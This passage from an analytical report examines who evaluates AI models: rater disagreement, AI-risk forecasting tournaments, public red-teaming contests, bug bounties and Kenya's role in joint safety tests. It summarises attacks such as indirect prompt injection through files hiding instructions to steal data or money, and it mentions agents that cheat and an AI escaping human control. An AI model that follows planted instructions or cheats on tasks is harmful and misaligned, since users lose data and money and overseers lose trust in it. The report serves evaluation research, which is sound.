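Homan and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, and it is not typical. The groups are so small that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. When they analysed all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender made a clear difference on its own, but some combinations of the two did. They estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White men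 or White women. The paper is inconsistent about age. The text says that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but a chart caption says that "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

Expertise made a difference too. Trust and safety experts had also labelled the 350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the majority view of the other raters in 34% of cases. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

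The 34% figure doesn't measure how often the ordinary raters were wrong. The experts came from the team that writes the guidelines for raters, so they were partly applying their own rules. They may have noticed real dangers that others missed, or they may have been stricter than most users would want. It's impossible to tell which from the ratings, because they could be checked only against other opinions.

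The chatbot is long out of date, but that matters less than it would in a test of a model's abilities, because the results concern differences between raters. For a developer that wants to know whether a chatbot offends or frightens its users, they support using a large, varied group of raters and publishing how each subgroup voted. They have little bearing on who should test a model for hacking skills, because a program can check the answers.

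### Specialists and skilled forecasters

Some predictions about AI can eventually be checked against what happens. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant subjects. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Both groups wrote out their reasoning, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others.

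They gave very different answers about AI. In an account of the results, Rose Hadshar and the institute report these median estimates for the year 2100:

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

An authority that asked the specialists about extinction would therefore have received an estimate about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions about a future so distant that they did not risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

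The specialists may also not have been typical of their field. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to figures in the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, so the 3% is the view of 29 AI specialists who were willing to spend months on the subject.

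A smaller project in 2023 shows how much the choice of participants can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the project recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Everyone in the worried group was a specialist recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. That group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Two of the sceptics were also specialists, so expertise alone did not determine which view people held.

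The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this effect, but the institute had not tested them.

### How the forecasts turned out

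By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
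| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists did so less. The four results favour the specialists' view of AI progress, probably by a ratio nearer to what one question would give, which is between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as unrelated, when faster progress in language models explains all four.

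It is also unclear how much of the specialists' success came from knowing more. On climate technology, the specialists again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would make their forecasts look well informed when it advances quickly.

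Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. These results give an authority choosing a panel more reason to include both groups than to choose between them.

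### Why a good record does not settle the larger question

Even given Goldman's respect for track records, the specialists' better forecasts of AI progress make their 3% estimate of extinction risk only slightly more credible than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The risk depends on how soon very capable AI arrives and on what it does after that, and a benchmark score is evidence mainly about the first.

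A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The specialists therefore thought extinction six times as likely even on the assumption that such AI was coming, and mathematics benchmarks can't show which group is right about that.

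The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and how much long-run risk they expected, so their records didn't favor either side. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. When both sides expect much the same thing in the next few years, their accuracy over that period can't show which side understands the danger better.

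Waiting until 2100 wouldn't do much to show which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then and the specialists gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to compare the forecasts.

The tournament tried to get around this by rewarding people for predicting what other participants would say about the distant future. Those who predicted the others best tended to expect less risk, and the five best AI specialists gave a median of 0.24% for extinction. But the superforecasters did better than the specialists mainly because they were good at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. Scoring AI evaluators by how well they predict their colleagues' opinions would have the same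 weakness.

AI systems can now build forecasting records of their own. By July 2026 the best had probably matched superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. As with human forecasters, their accuracy on questions that resolve within weeks or months is little evidence of how well they can forecast the end of the century.

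An AI evaluator's record of reporting what current models can do would have a similar limit. It would be good evidence of how reliable the evaluator's next test of the same kind will be, but much weaker evidence of how well they can predict whether a future model will try to escape human control.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies gave the same AI model to differently qualified teams and compared what they found. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much a doctorate or a few years at a frontier developer improves an evaluation.

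An experimenter could give a hidden-flaw test to two kinds of team, such as former employees of AI companies and self-taught testers, and compare how many flaws each found and how many false alarms each raised. Both would get the same access, computing budget and time.

The main difficulty is finding enough teams. Suppose the share of flaws a team finds typically differs from its group's average by about 15 percentage points. The experimenter would then need about ten teams of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the two groups. Twenty teams would be a large share of such a small field. Individuals would be easier to recruit than organisations, but the experimenter would learn less about how well teams work.

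A study of how payment affects evaluators could use fewer teams if each team tested some models for a fee from the developer and others for a fee from a central fund. Researchers would then compare each team's reports under the two arrangements. This design follows the Gujarat experiment, where some audit firms worked under both sets of rules.

Comparing how people interpret evidence would be cheaper still. As in DICES, researchers could show everyone the same material, perhaps 300 records of AI agents at work, including some they had set up to contain cheating. They could produce the records with an open model, so they wouldn't need a developer's permission. Machine learning researchers, fraud investigators and people with no relevant training could then mark the records where they thought an agent had cheated. The experiment would test only one part of an evaluator's job, since someone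 who is good at spotting deception in a transcript may not know how to provoke it.

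## Testers without research credentials

People with very different backgrounds already test the same AI models in public contests, but nobody has used these contests to compare testers who have doctorates with those who are self-taught. The contests do show what volunteers can find, and how much that depends on the tasks, the time available and the prize money.

### Hackers and students at DEF CON

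In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. They included 220 students from 18 states, according to the organisers' summary, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic mistake or invent an American law. Participants who thought they had succeeded could submit the conversation for grading. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%.

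Contestants found it much easier to get chatbots to make factual errors than hateful statements. Graders accepted 76% of submissions on faulty maths and 61% on false geography, but only 20% of those that tried to get a chatbot to excuse human rights abuses, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*. Contestants often did best by asking a question that contained a mistake. One asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described Qatar's large ore reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

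Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the co-organiser Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' misconceptions. Finding that problem didn't require a specialist, because ordinary users often ask misguided questions.

The percentages don't measure how often chatbots go wrong, since people submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded. About 15% of all 17,469 conversations succeeded. Readers can't use the data to rank the companies either. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints part of the final report, explains that the data did not identify the companies. Some supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied systems with extra safeguards.

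Letting volunteers choose their own tasks left gaps in coverage. The hidden credit card number task drew 2,350 conversations, while only 191 tested whether a model overcorrects for bias by treating majority and minority groups differently. A contracted evaluator would have had to cover both. Skill also varied widely, with 21 successful submissions for the winner and about one for the average participant.

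The organisers set a harder problem in 2024. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by a prizewinner, reports that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is supposed to do. This task is closer to an audit because it compares a model with its developer's claims.

### Singapore's language experts

In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence invited 54 people from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias. Most were experts in language, society or culture, and the organisers didn't expect them to know how to evaluate a model. They still had ties to academia. Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national informatics institute, the country's AI Safety Institute and a deep learning association, according to the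 University of Tokyo (2024).

The participants helped decide what to test. IMDA gave them nine categories of bias, based on a benchmark written for the United States. Indian participants added caste, and South Korean participants added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. The absence of caste from the original list is the kind of gap Fricker had in mind.

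The testers had to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks. In half a day they flagged 2,209 responses, of which the annotators accepted 1,335 as biased, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). A single question was enough in 86% of the successful cases. Flattering questions, such as which province has the prettiest people, worked especially well.

A follow-up in December let 308 people from seven countries take part online. The annotators accepted 61% of the responses these participants flagged, compared with 60% for the invited experts, so the online group seems to have been about as good as the experts at recognising what the annotators would count as bias. But the two rounds ran under different conditions, and the figures don't show which group found the more serious problems.

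The annotators had the harder job. In the first round, each country had one annotator for its language, so one person's idea of bias could affect a whole country's results. In one disputed case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA thought it might reflect a common preference for a partner with a similar background. Some testers forced a model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes. The model may have picked whichever group came first, which IMDA could have checked by reversing the order.

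About 69% of the successful cases were in regional languages. This doesn't prove that the safeguards were weaker in those languages, because the percentage doesn't account for how many attempts the testers made in each language.

For Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 testers, including linguists and sociologists as well as AI and security specialists. After some training, they had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated AI applications in English and the same seven in a regional language. Everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six solved them all, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

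This time IMDA calculated success rates per attempt for four broad types of attack. Three worked more often in regional languages than in English, by 1 to 31 percentage points, and the fourth worked more often in English, by 11 points. The Vietnamese testers finished their easy tasks within 30 minutes but had much less success with the same approach in other languages. A developer therefore can't assume that a test in Vietnamese will reveal the weaknesses of a Malay or Khmer version.

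### Contests for prize money

Gray Swan, a security company that also tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, now runs the largest public contests. In one contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a month, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. About 3% of the attacks succeeded, and every agent failed at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers' paper, calls the participants "expert red teamers", although the contest was public.

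A later contest tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page. Britain's AI Security Institute and several frontier developers sponsored it, and 464 people attacked 13 models, mostly over two weeks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks. The American government's evaluators at CAISI helped analyse the data, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

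| Exercise | Testers | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted | Accepted per tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 | 42% | 1 |
| Singapore, in person, 2024 | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% | 25 |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% | 6 |
| Gray Swan, published in 2026 | 464 | 67,634 | 8,648 | 13% | 19 |

The tasks were too different for these figures to show which group was the most skilled, but the figures do help answer the objection that volunteers find only surface faults. That objection reasonably describes much of DEF CON, where people had less than an hour and could score points by getting a model to make arithmetic errors. Contestants who had weeks to work and could win money found security failures that the developers' own tests had not eliminated.

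The objection that participants choose themselves is harder to answer. People who enter hacking contests tend to enjoy hacking, so a contest may reveal little about the problems of elderly users or frightened teenagers. This matters a lot when an evaluator wants to know how common or serious a problem is, but less when the aim is to prove that a weakness exists, since one successful attack by anyone is enough.

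Contests can also identify skilled people who have no credentials. An authority could accept a strong record in such contests as evidence that someone is good at breaking safeguards, but not that they can design a test or interpret its results.

### Bug bounties and uninvited audits

OpenAI has rewarded reports of 409 security vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026 it opened a second public bounty, for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by November the company had raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 and was planning a security sprint with outside researchers.

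OpenAI still decides which findings qualify for a reward. An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify for the company's safety bounty, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This rule keeps OpenAI from spending time on flukes but excludes some serious flaws. If an attack works one time in five, a criminal who tries it on 1,000 people's agents can expect to hijack about 200.

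The bounty also suits some kinds of knowledge better than others, because it focuses on agents, confidential information and account integrity. OpenAI may reward reports of other direct harm to users, case by case, if they include practical steps to fix the problem. A mother who notices that a chatbot is encouraging her daughter's eating disorder has found something important, but she probably can't tell OpenAI how to fix its model.

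Open programmes are also becoming harder to run. In July 2026 the software platform GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after receiving many AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). If AI developers respond to bad reports by relying on people they already know, newcomers will lose one of the few ways to take part without an established reputation.

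Users sometimes audit a product without being asked. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and posted pairs of pictures to demonstrate it. Twitter's own researchers, by then led by Chowdhury, later measured a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people, and the company moved away from automatic cropping. The users had spotted a real bias, but their striking examples couldn't show how large it was. Twitter could measure it because it had the system and could run many comparisons.

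### Protection for good-faith testers

Someone who tests a chatbot without permission may break its terms of service, and could lose their account or face legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Testers need protection from suspension as well as lawsuits, because they can't finish the work if they lose their account partway through.

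A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of problems, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system addresses a problem that Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described at the October 2024 workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker. It is unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies have built products on. At the same event, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a similar scheme that included a process for settling disputes over reports. A standard form would particularly help unknown testers, because a company could check the evidence without first deciding whether the sender was important.

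The security company HackerOne turned part of this into a ready-made policy in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else sues them. The policy covers only systems the organisation owns or controls, so a tester who probes a shop's chatbot may need promises from both the shop and the developer of the underlying model.

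Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) names no developer that had adopted the policy. OpenAI's safety bounty puts part of Longpre and colleagues' 2025 proposal into practice by giving outsiders a public way to report some safety flaws. It is much narrower than the programme they wanted, since it excludes most ways of getting around a model's content rules.

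### What moderators and disabled people know

Supporters of wider participation argue that some people know things about AI that professional evaluators don't, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew things about sheep that government scientists didn't. Data workers label the examples that models learn from, and content moderators spend years reading threats and abuse. A moderator who worked on posts about Ethiopia's civil war may recognise a threat in local slang that an English-speaking evaluator would miss.

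The sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched the Data Workers' Inquiry in 2024, which helps data workers and moderators study their own workplaces and publish the results. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated content for Meta in Nairobi, wrote about trauma and drug dependency among African moderators. Such inquiries are good evidence that these workers can investigate conditions that outsiders rarely see. But they concentrate on pay, health and treatment at work, so they don't show that moderators would find more flaws in a model than other testers.

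The evidence for including disabled testers is more direct. Waters (2026), in *AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation for accessibility*, wants red teams to include accessibility experts, disability rights advocates and people with various disabilities. Waters reviews a survey of 40 adults with physical disabilities about sensing technology. Respondents described automatic doors that closed before a wheelchair was through and motion sensors that failed to detect wheelchair users. Engineers who don't use wheelchairs could miss both problems even after repeated testing.

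Waters's framework still needs to be tested. Waters says in the abstract that case studies demonstrate its benefits, but collected no new data and describes the examples as illustrative. Kalkar and colleagues cite the framework to show why evaluation teams need people with local or personal knowledge. Waters and Chowdhury are two of that paper's four authors, so it shouldn't count as an independent endorsement of either the framework or public red teaming.

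### Where experience is evidence

Deaf viewers' lived experience counts as evidence in caption testing. Developers have traditionally scored speech recognition by its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words. If a doctor says, "Do not take this with alcohol," a caption that drops "this" and one that drops "not" each have one error in six words. They get the same score, even though only the second could put a patient in danger.

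*Artificial Intelligence Fairness in the Context of Accessibility Research on Intelligent Systems* (2019) describes research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people judged automatic captions. Their opinions matched a measure the researchers had proposed more closely than they matched the word error rate. The captions exist to help these viewers follow speech, so their reports of whether they can follow it are part of the result. The evaluator still has to ask enough people, and to check comprehension as well as opinion, since a viewer may not notice when a caption leaves out the word "not".

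A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus would work, but a volunteer who persuaded the model to produce them might not know. Surviving an epidemic gives someone a strong reason to care about the answer but doesn't equip them to judge it. Publishing the instructions to find out would be reckless. OpenAI reasonably limits its biological testing to private campaigns that researchers apply to join, although an applicant's skill should matter more than the name of their employer.

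Many evaluations need both professional expertise and personal experience, and neither can replace the other. If a chatbot advises people with diabetes, for example, a doctor can tell whether the dose is right, while patients can tell whether they would understand the advice at three in the morning with low blood sugar.

Even when testers' own experience counts as evidence, organisers often ask them only for examples and have other people judge those examples. At DEF CON, the organisers wrote the tasks and graders decided which answers counted. Singapore's experts had more influence because they proposed and ranked the categories of bias, but the organisers chose the final five. Annotators also rejected about 40% of what the experts flagged, though some of those rejections were probably right. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation partly as a way to raise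 awareness of how AI systems fail, which is worthwhile but gives participants no say in the verdict.

Affected people could share authority over a test's design without deciding everything. For example, deaf testers could help choose how to measure caption quality and set the pass mark, and engineers could then run the test. If the developer wanted to release a system that failed, it would have to explain why it was overruling the people who depend on the captions.

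## Non-Western evaluators in international testing

National institutes can also supply material for a test without deciding how to run or score it. In 2025, staff at Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten tasks about fraud for an international test of AI agents. Singapore's institute ran the tasks on its own software, wrote the scoring guide and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues begin with this case and ask what an evaluator needs, besides being included in a test, to decide for itself how to do the work. They studied twelve African projects and three joint tests by national institutes.

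### Who designs a test and who controls what it runs on

Their framework, PAAI, has four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

An evaluator's power has two parts, design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority has two levels. An evaluator with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and which automated scorer to use. One with content authority only contributes tasks, data or language skills under somebody else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access that a test depends on. An evaluator has it if no provider can withdraw those resources at will during the project. A charitable grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, but free credits from a cloud company give only partial control.

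Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, including how long they last and whether the evaluator runs the model or only reads answers someone else collected. Adequacy covers technical rigour and fit with local conditions. A team with plenty of computing power could still learn little about how a chatbot advises patients in Kampala if it only translated American exam questions.

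A team is independent if it can choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and continue its work without a provider's approval. Adan and colleagues record co-authorship separately because someone can get credit for a study without having any of these freedoms.

The two kinds of authority combine into four arrangements:

- extractive collaboration, where outsiders control the infrastructure and all or much of the design;
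- dependent innovation, where a team designs the evaluation but would need other people's infrastructure to run or sustain it;
- constrained independence, where a team leads the design and controls at least some of the infrastructure, but lacks the resources to expand or continue;
- execution without design, where an organisation runs tests that others wrote.

The African projects fell into the first three. The fourth appeared only in the joint tests.

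### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for evaluations carried out between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. To be included, a project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough documentation to assess at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The review covers only projects visible in public documents, so it may miss work that nobody wrote up.

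In the table, the first four projects are extractive collaborations, the next five are dependent innovation and the last three are constrained independence.

| Project | What it evaluated | Who led the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test | Chatbot safety in ten languages | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Joint agent test | Fraud, data leaks and hacking | Partly Kenya | Outsiders | Minimal |
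| Georgia Tech | Cultural bias in medical models | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Barcelona | A model that reads fetal ultrasound scans | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science knowledge and truthfulness in six languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks across 64 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
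| Qhala | OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark | Africans | None used | Critique only |
| Rwanda review | Studies of AI in African universities | Africans | None used | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | Africans | Partly Africans | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | Africans | Africans | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | Africans | Africans | High |

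In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain designed the model and did all the analysis. Ten co-authors from African institutions got credit for collecting images. The Georgia Tech researchers, working with Google Research, took their information about African herbal remedies from published literature and had no co-authors at African institutions. The term "extractive collaboration" doesn't fit the Georgia Tech work well, since nobody in Africa seems to have collaborated on it.

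Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed the Uhura benchmark and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the paper's co-authors worked at the company. Masakhane could publish what it found, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have cut off its access.

The two most independent projects were cheap. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a total of about 20 hours on high-end processors, funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The South African team behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. It used university computers and some paid cloud services, and volunteers labelled the tweets.

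But neither project tested a frontier model, and a team can control its own infrastructure much more easily when the model is small enough for the team to run. None of the twelve projects documented access to an unreleased version of a proprietary model or to its inner workings. By the same standards, METR would probably rate no higher than "partial", because OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide not to invite it back.

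Adan and colleagues report that teams with design authority but no infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence. They caution that the link between independence and infrastructure is partly a result of their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

The caution should probably go further. Under the coding rules, a team that controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure someone else can withdraw is rated "partial", and only a team that also controls the running of the tests can be rated "high". A team with design authority alone could therefore hardly have scored above "partial". The more informative result is that Africans led the design of eight of the twelve projects but fully controlled the infrastructure in only two.

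The researchers also seem to have coded company credits inconsistently. Following their rules, they gave Lelapa AI, in South Africa, "partial" infrastructure authority because it used free Microsoft credits. AfroBench also ran on company credits, but they coded its infrastructure as external. They may have treated the two differently because Lelapa was testing its own model. Both projects were coded as partially independent, so the difference affects their labels more than the main result.

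### Kenya, Canada and Singapore in the joint tests

A shortage of money in Africa could explain much of this pattern. To check, Adan and colleagues also looked at the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members are mostly rich and which has published three joint tests. In its founding mission statement, the network promises to recognise cultural and linguistic diversity and to share the benefits of AI with countries "at all stages of development" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). Kenya is its only African member.

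The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the United States, Britain and Singapore led the network's first test. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report names only the three leaders, so it is unknown whether Kenya took part.

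Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. They had discussed which harms to cover, but Singapore built the tools for measuring them, wrote the marking guide and ran the main tests. Kenya's staff marked the answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the Kiswahili chapter of the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They noticed that models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

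Kenya did more in the third test, in July 2025. The institutes gave AI agents simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to move money or read private files without affecting anyone (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

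Singapore led the tests on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led the tests on hacking. Kenya's staff wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools those tasks needed. The other fraud tasks came from existing public benchmarks. Kenya's staff also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped to analyse the hacking tests. Kenya therefore gained authority over some of the test content, but Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks, and the rules for passing them came from the shared framework. For example, if a task asked for something harmful, an agent passed only by refusing outright.

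The next table counts each institute's roles across the three tests.

| Institute | Tests it led | Tests in which it ran models | Tests it led or designed new parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
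| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means only that the reports mention no such role. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants', and official accounts sometimes differ. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader of the July test, which would raise Japan's count.

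Western countries did not always run the tests while others supplied the labour, as the roles of Singapore and Canada show. Singapore, which also organised the public challenges described earlier, led all three tests. Canada did the translation and marking for Farsi and Cantonese and wrote both analyses, but there is no record of it running a model or designing a new part. By this count, it had less authority than Kenya. Canada does not lack money. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that its government is putting $150 million into the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

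A division between rich and poor countries fits somewhat better, with Canada as the exception. But Kenya is the only lower-middle-income country in the table, and one case can't establish a pattern. Adan and colleagues emphasise instead the division between the institutes that lead a test and the rest. In every test, the leaders ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The EU's AI Office had the reverse of Kenya's role in July 2025. It was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but there is no record that the Office designed any part of them.

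The older account of a divide between the West and the rest still partly describes who takes part at all, since none of the ten institutes is from Latin America, China or India.

Letting one institute run everything makes sense because, if each had tested its own language with its own software, a gap between French and Kiswahili might have come from the software. France and South Korea ran their own variations alongside Singapore's main test in July, so Kenya could presumably have done the same without spoiling the comparison. Running its ten tasks once on both agents, in English and Kiswahili, would have taken 40 runs, which a government institute could surely manage. The records don't show whether Kenya asked to do this, or whether Kenya and Canada preferred to specialise in other work.

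### Where automated scoring worked worst

In the July test, two AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people then marked the same records. The models disagreed with the people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Errors on that scale could badly distort a result. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, and the judge is equally likely to misread a pass or a failure. If the judge is wrong 15% of the time in one language and 40% in another, it would report about 29 failures in the first and 44 in the second, so the same behaviour would look much more dangerous in the second language. If the judge instead missed all 20 failures and made no other mistakes, it would give the agent a perfect score while disagreeing with people on only 20 tasks.

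Seah and colleagues avoided this problem in their own safety results by calculating pass rates from the human marks. The risk is greater for later tests that rely on AI judges alone to save money. Even the human marks may not have been fully independent, because the markers could see the AI judges' verdicts and may have been influenced to agree with them. The judges' real error rates could therefore be higher than those measured.

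Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of people with little or no authority over the tools. Kenya's staff spoke Kiswahili but had to use instruments others had designed, and India had no institute in the test. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records can't show that this lack of authority caused the errors.

The errors have other plausible causes. AI models generally learn from much less text in Telugu or Kiswahili than in English or French, and one of the two judges was a small model whose developer claimed support only for English. The second joint test also gives a reason to doubt that authority explains the errors. Its automated scorer disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, ahead of Telugu at 15%, even though Japan had co-led the test and run some tests of its own.

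Leading a test doesn't guarantee good scoring in the leader's language, but it may help fix bad scoring, because someone who notices an error can change the tool. Drawing on the second test, the organisers added another judge for the third and tried translating its instructions into the language of each task. France also tried a different set of instructions for the judge.

To find the cause, a future test could have Kenya's institute write its own instructions for judging Kiswahili, and the organisers could compare the error rate with that of the standard instructions. If Kenya's version produced far fewer errors, control over the scoring would clearly matter. If both versions produced many errors, the problem would more likely be the judge model, and letting Kenya write the instructions wouldn't fix it.

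### Experts appointed by governments

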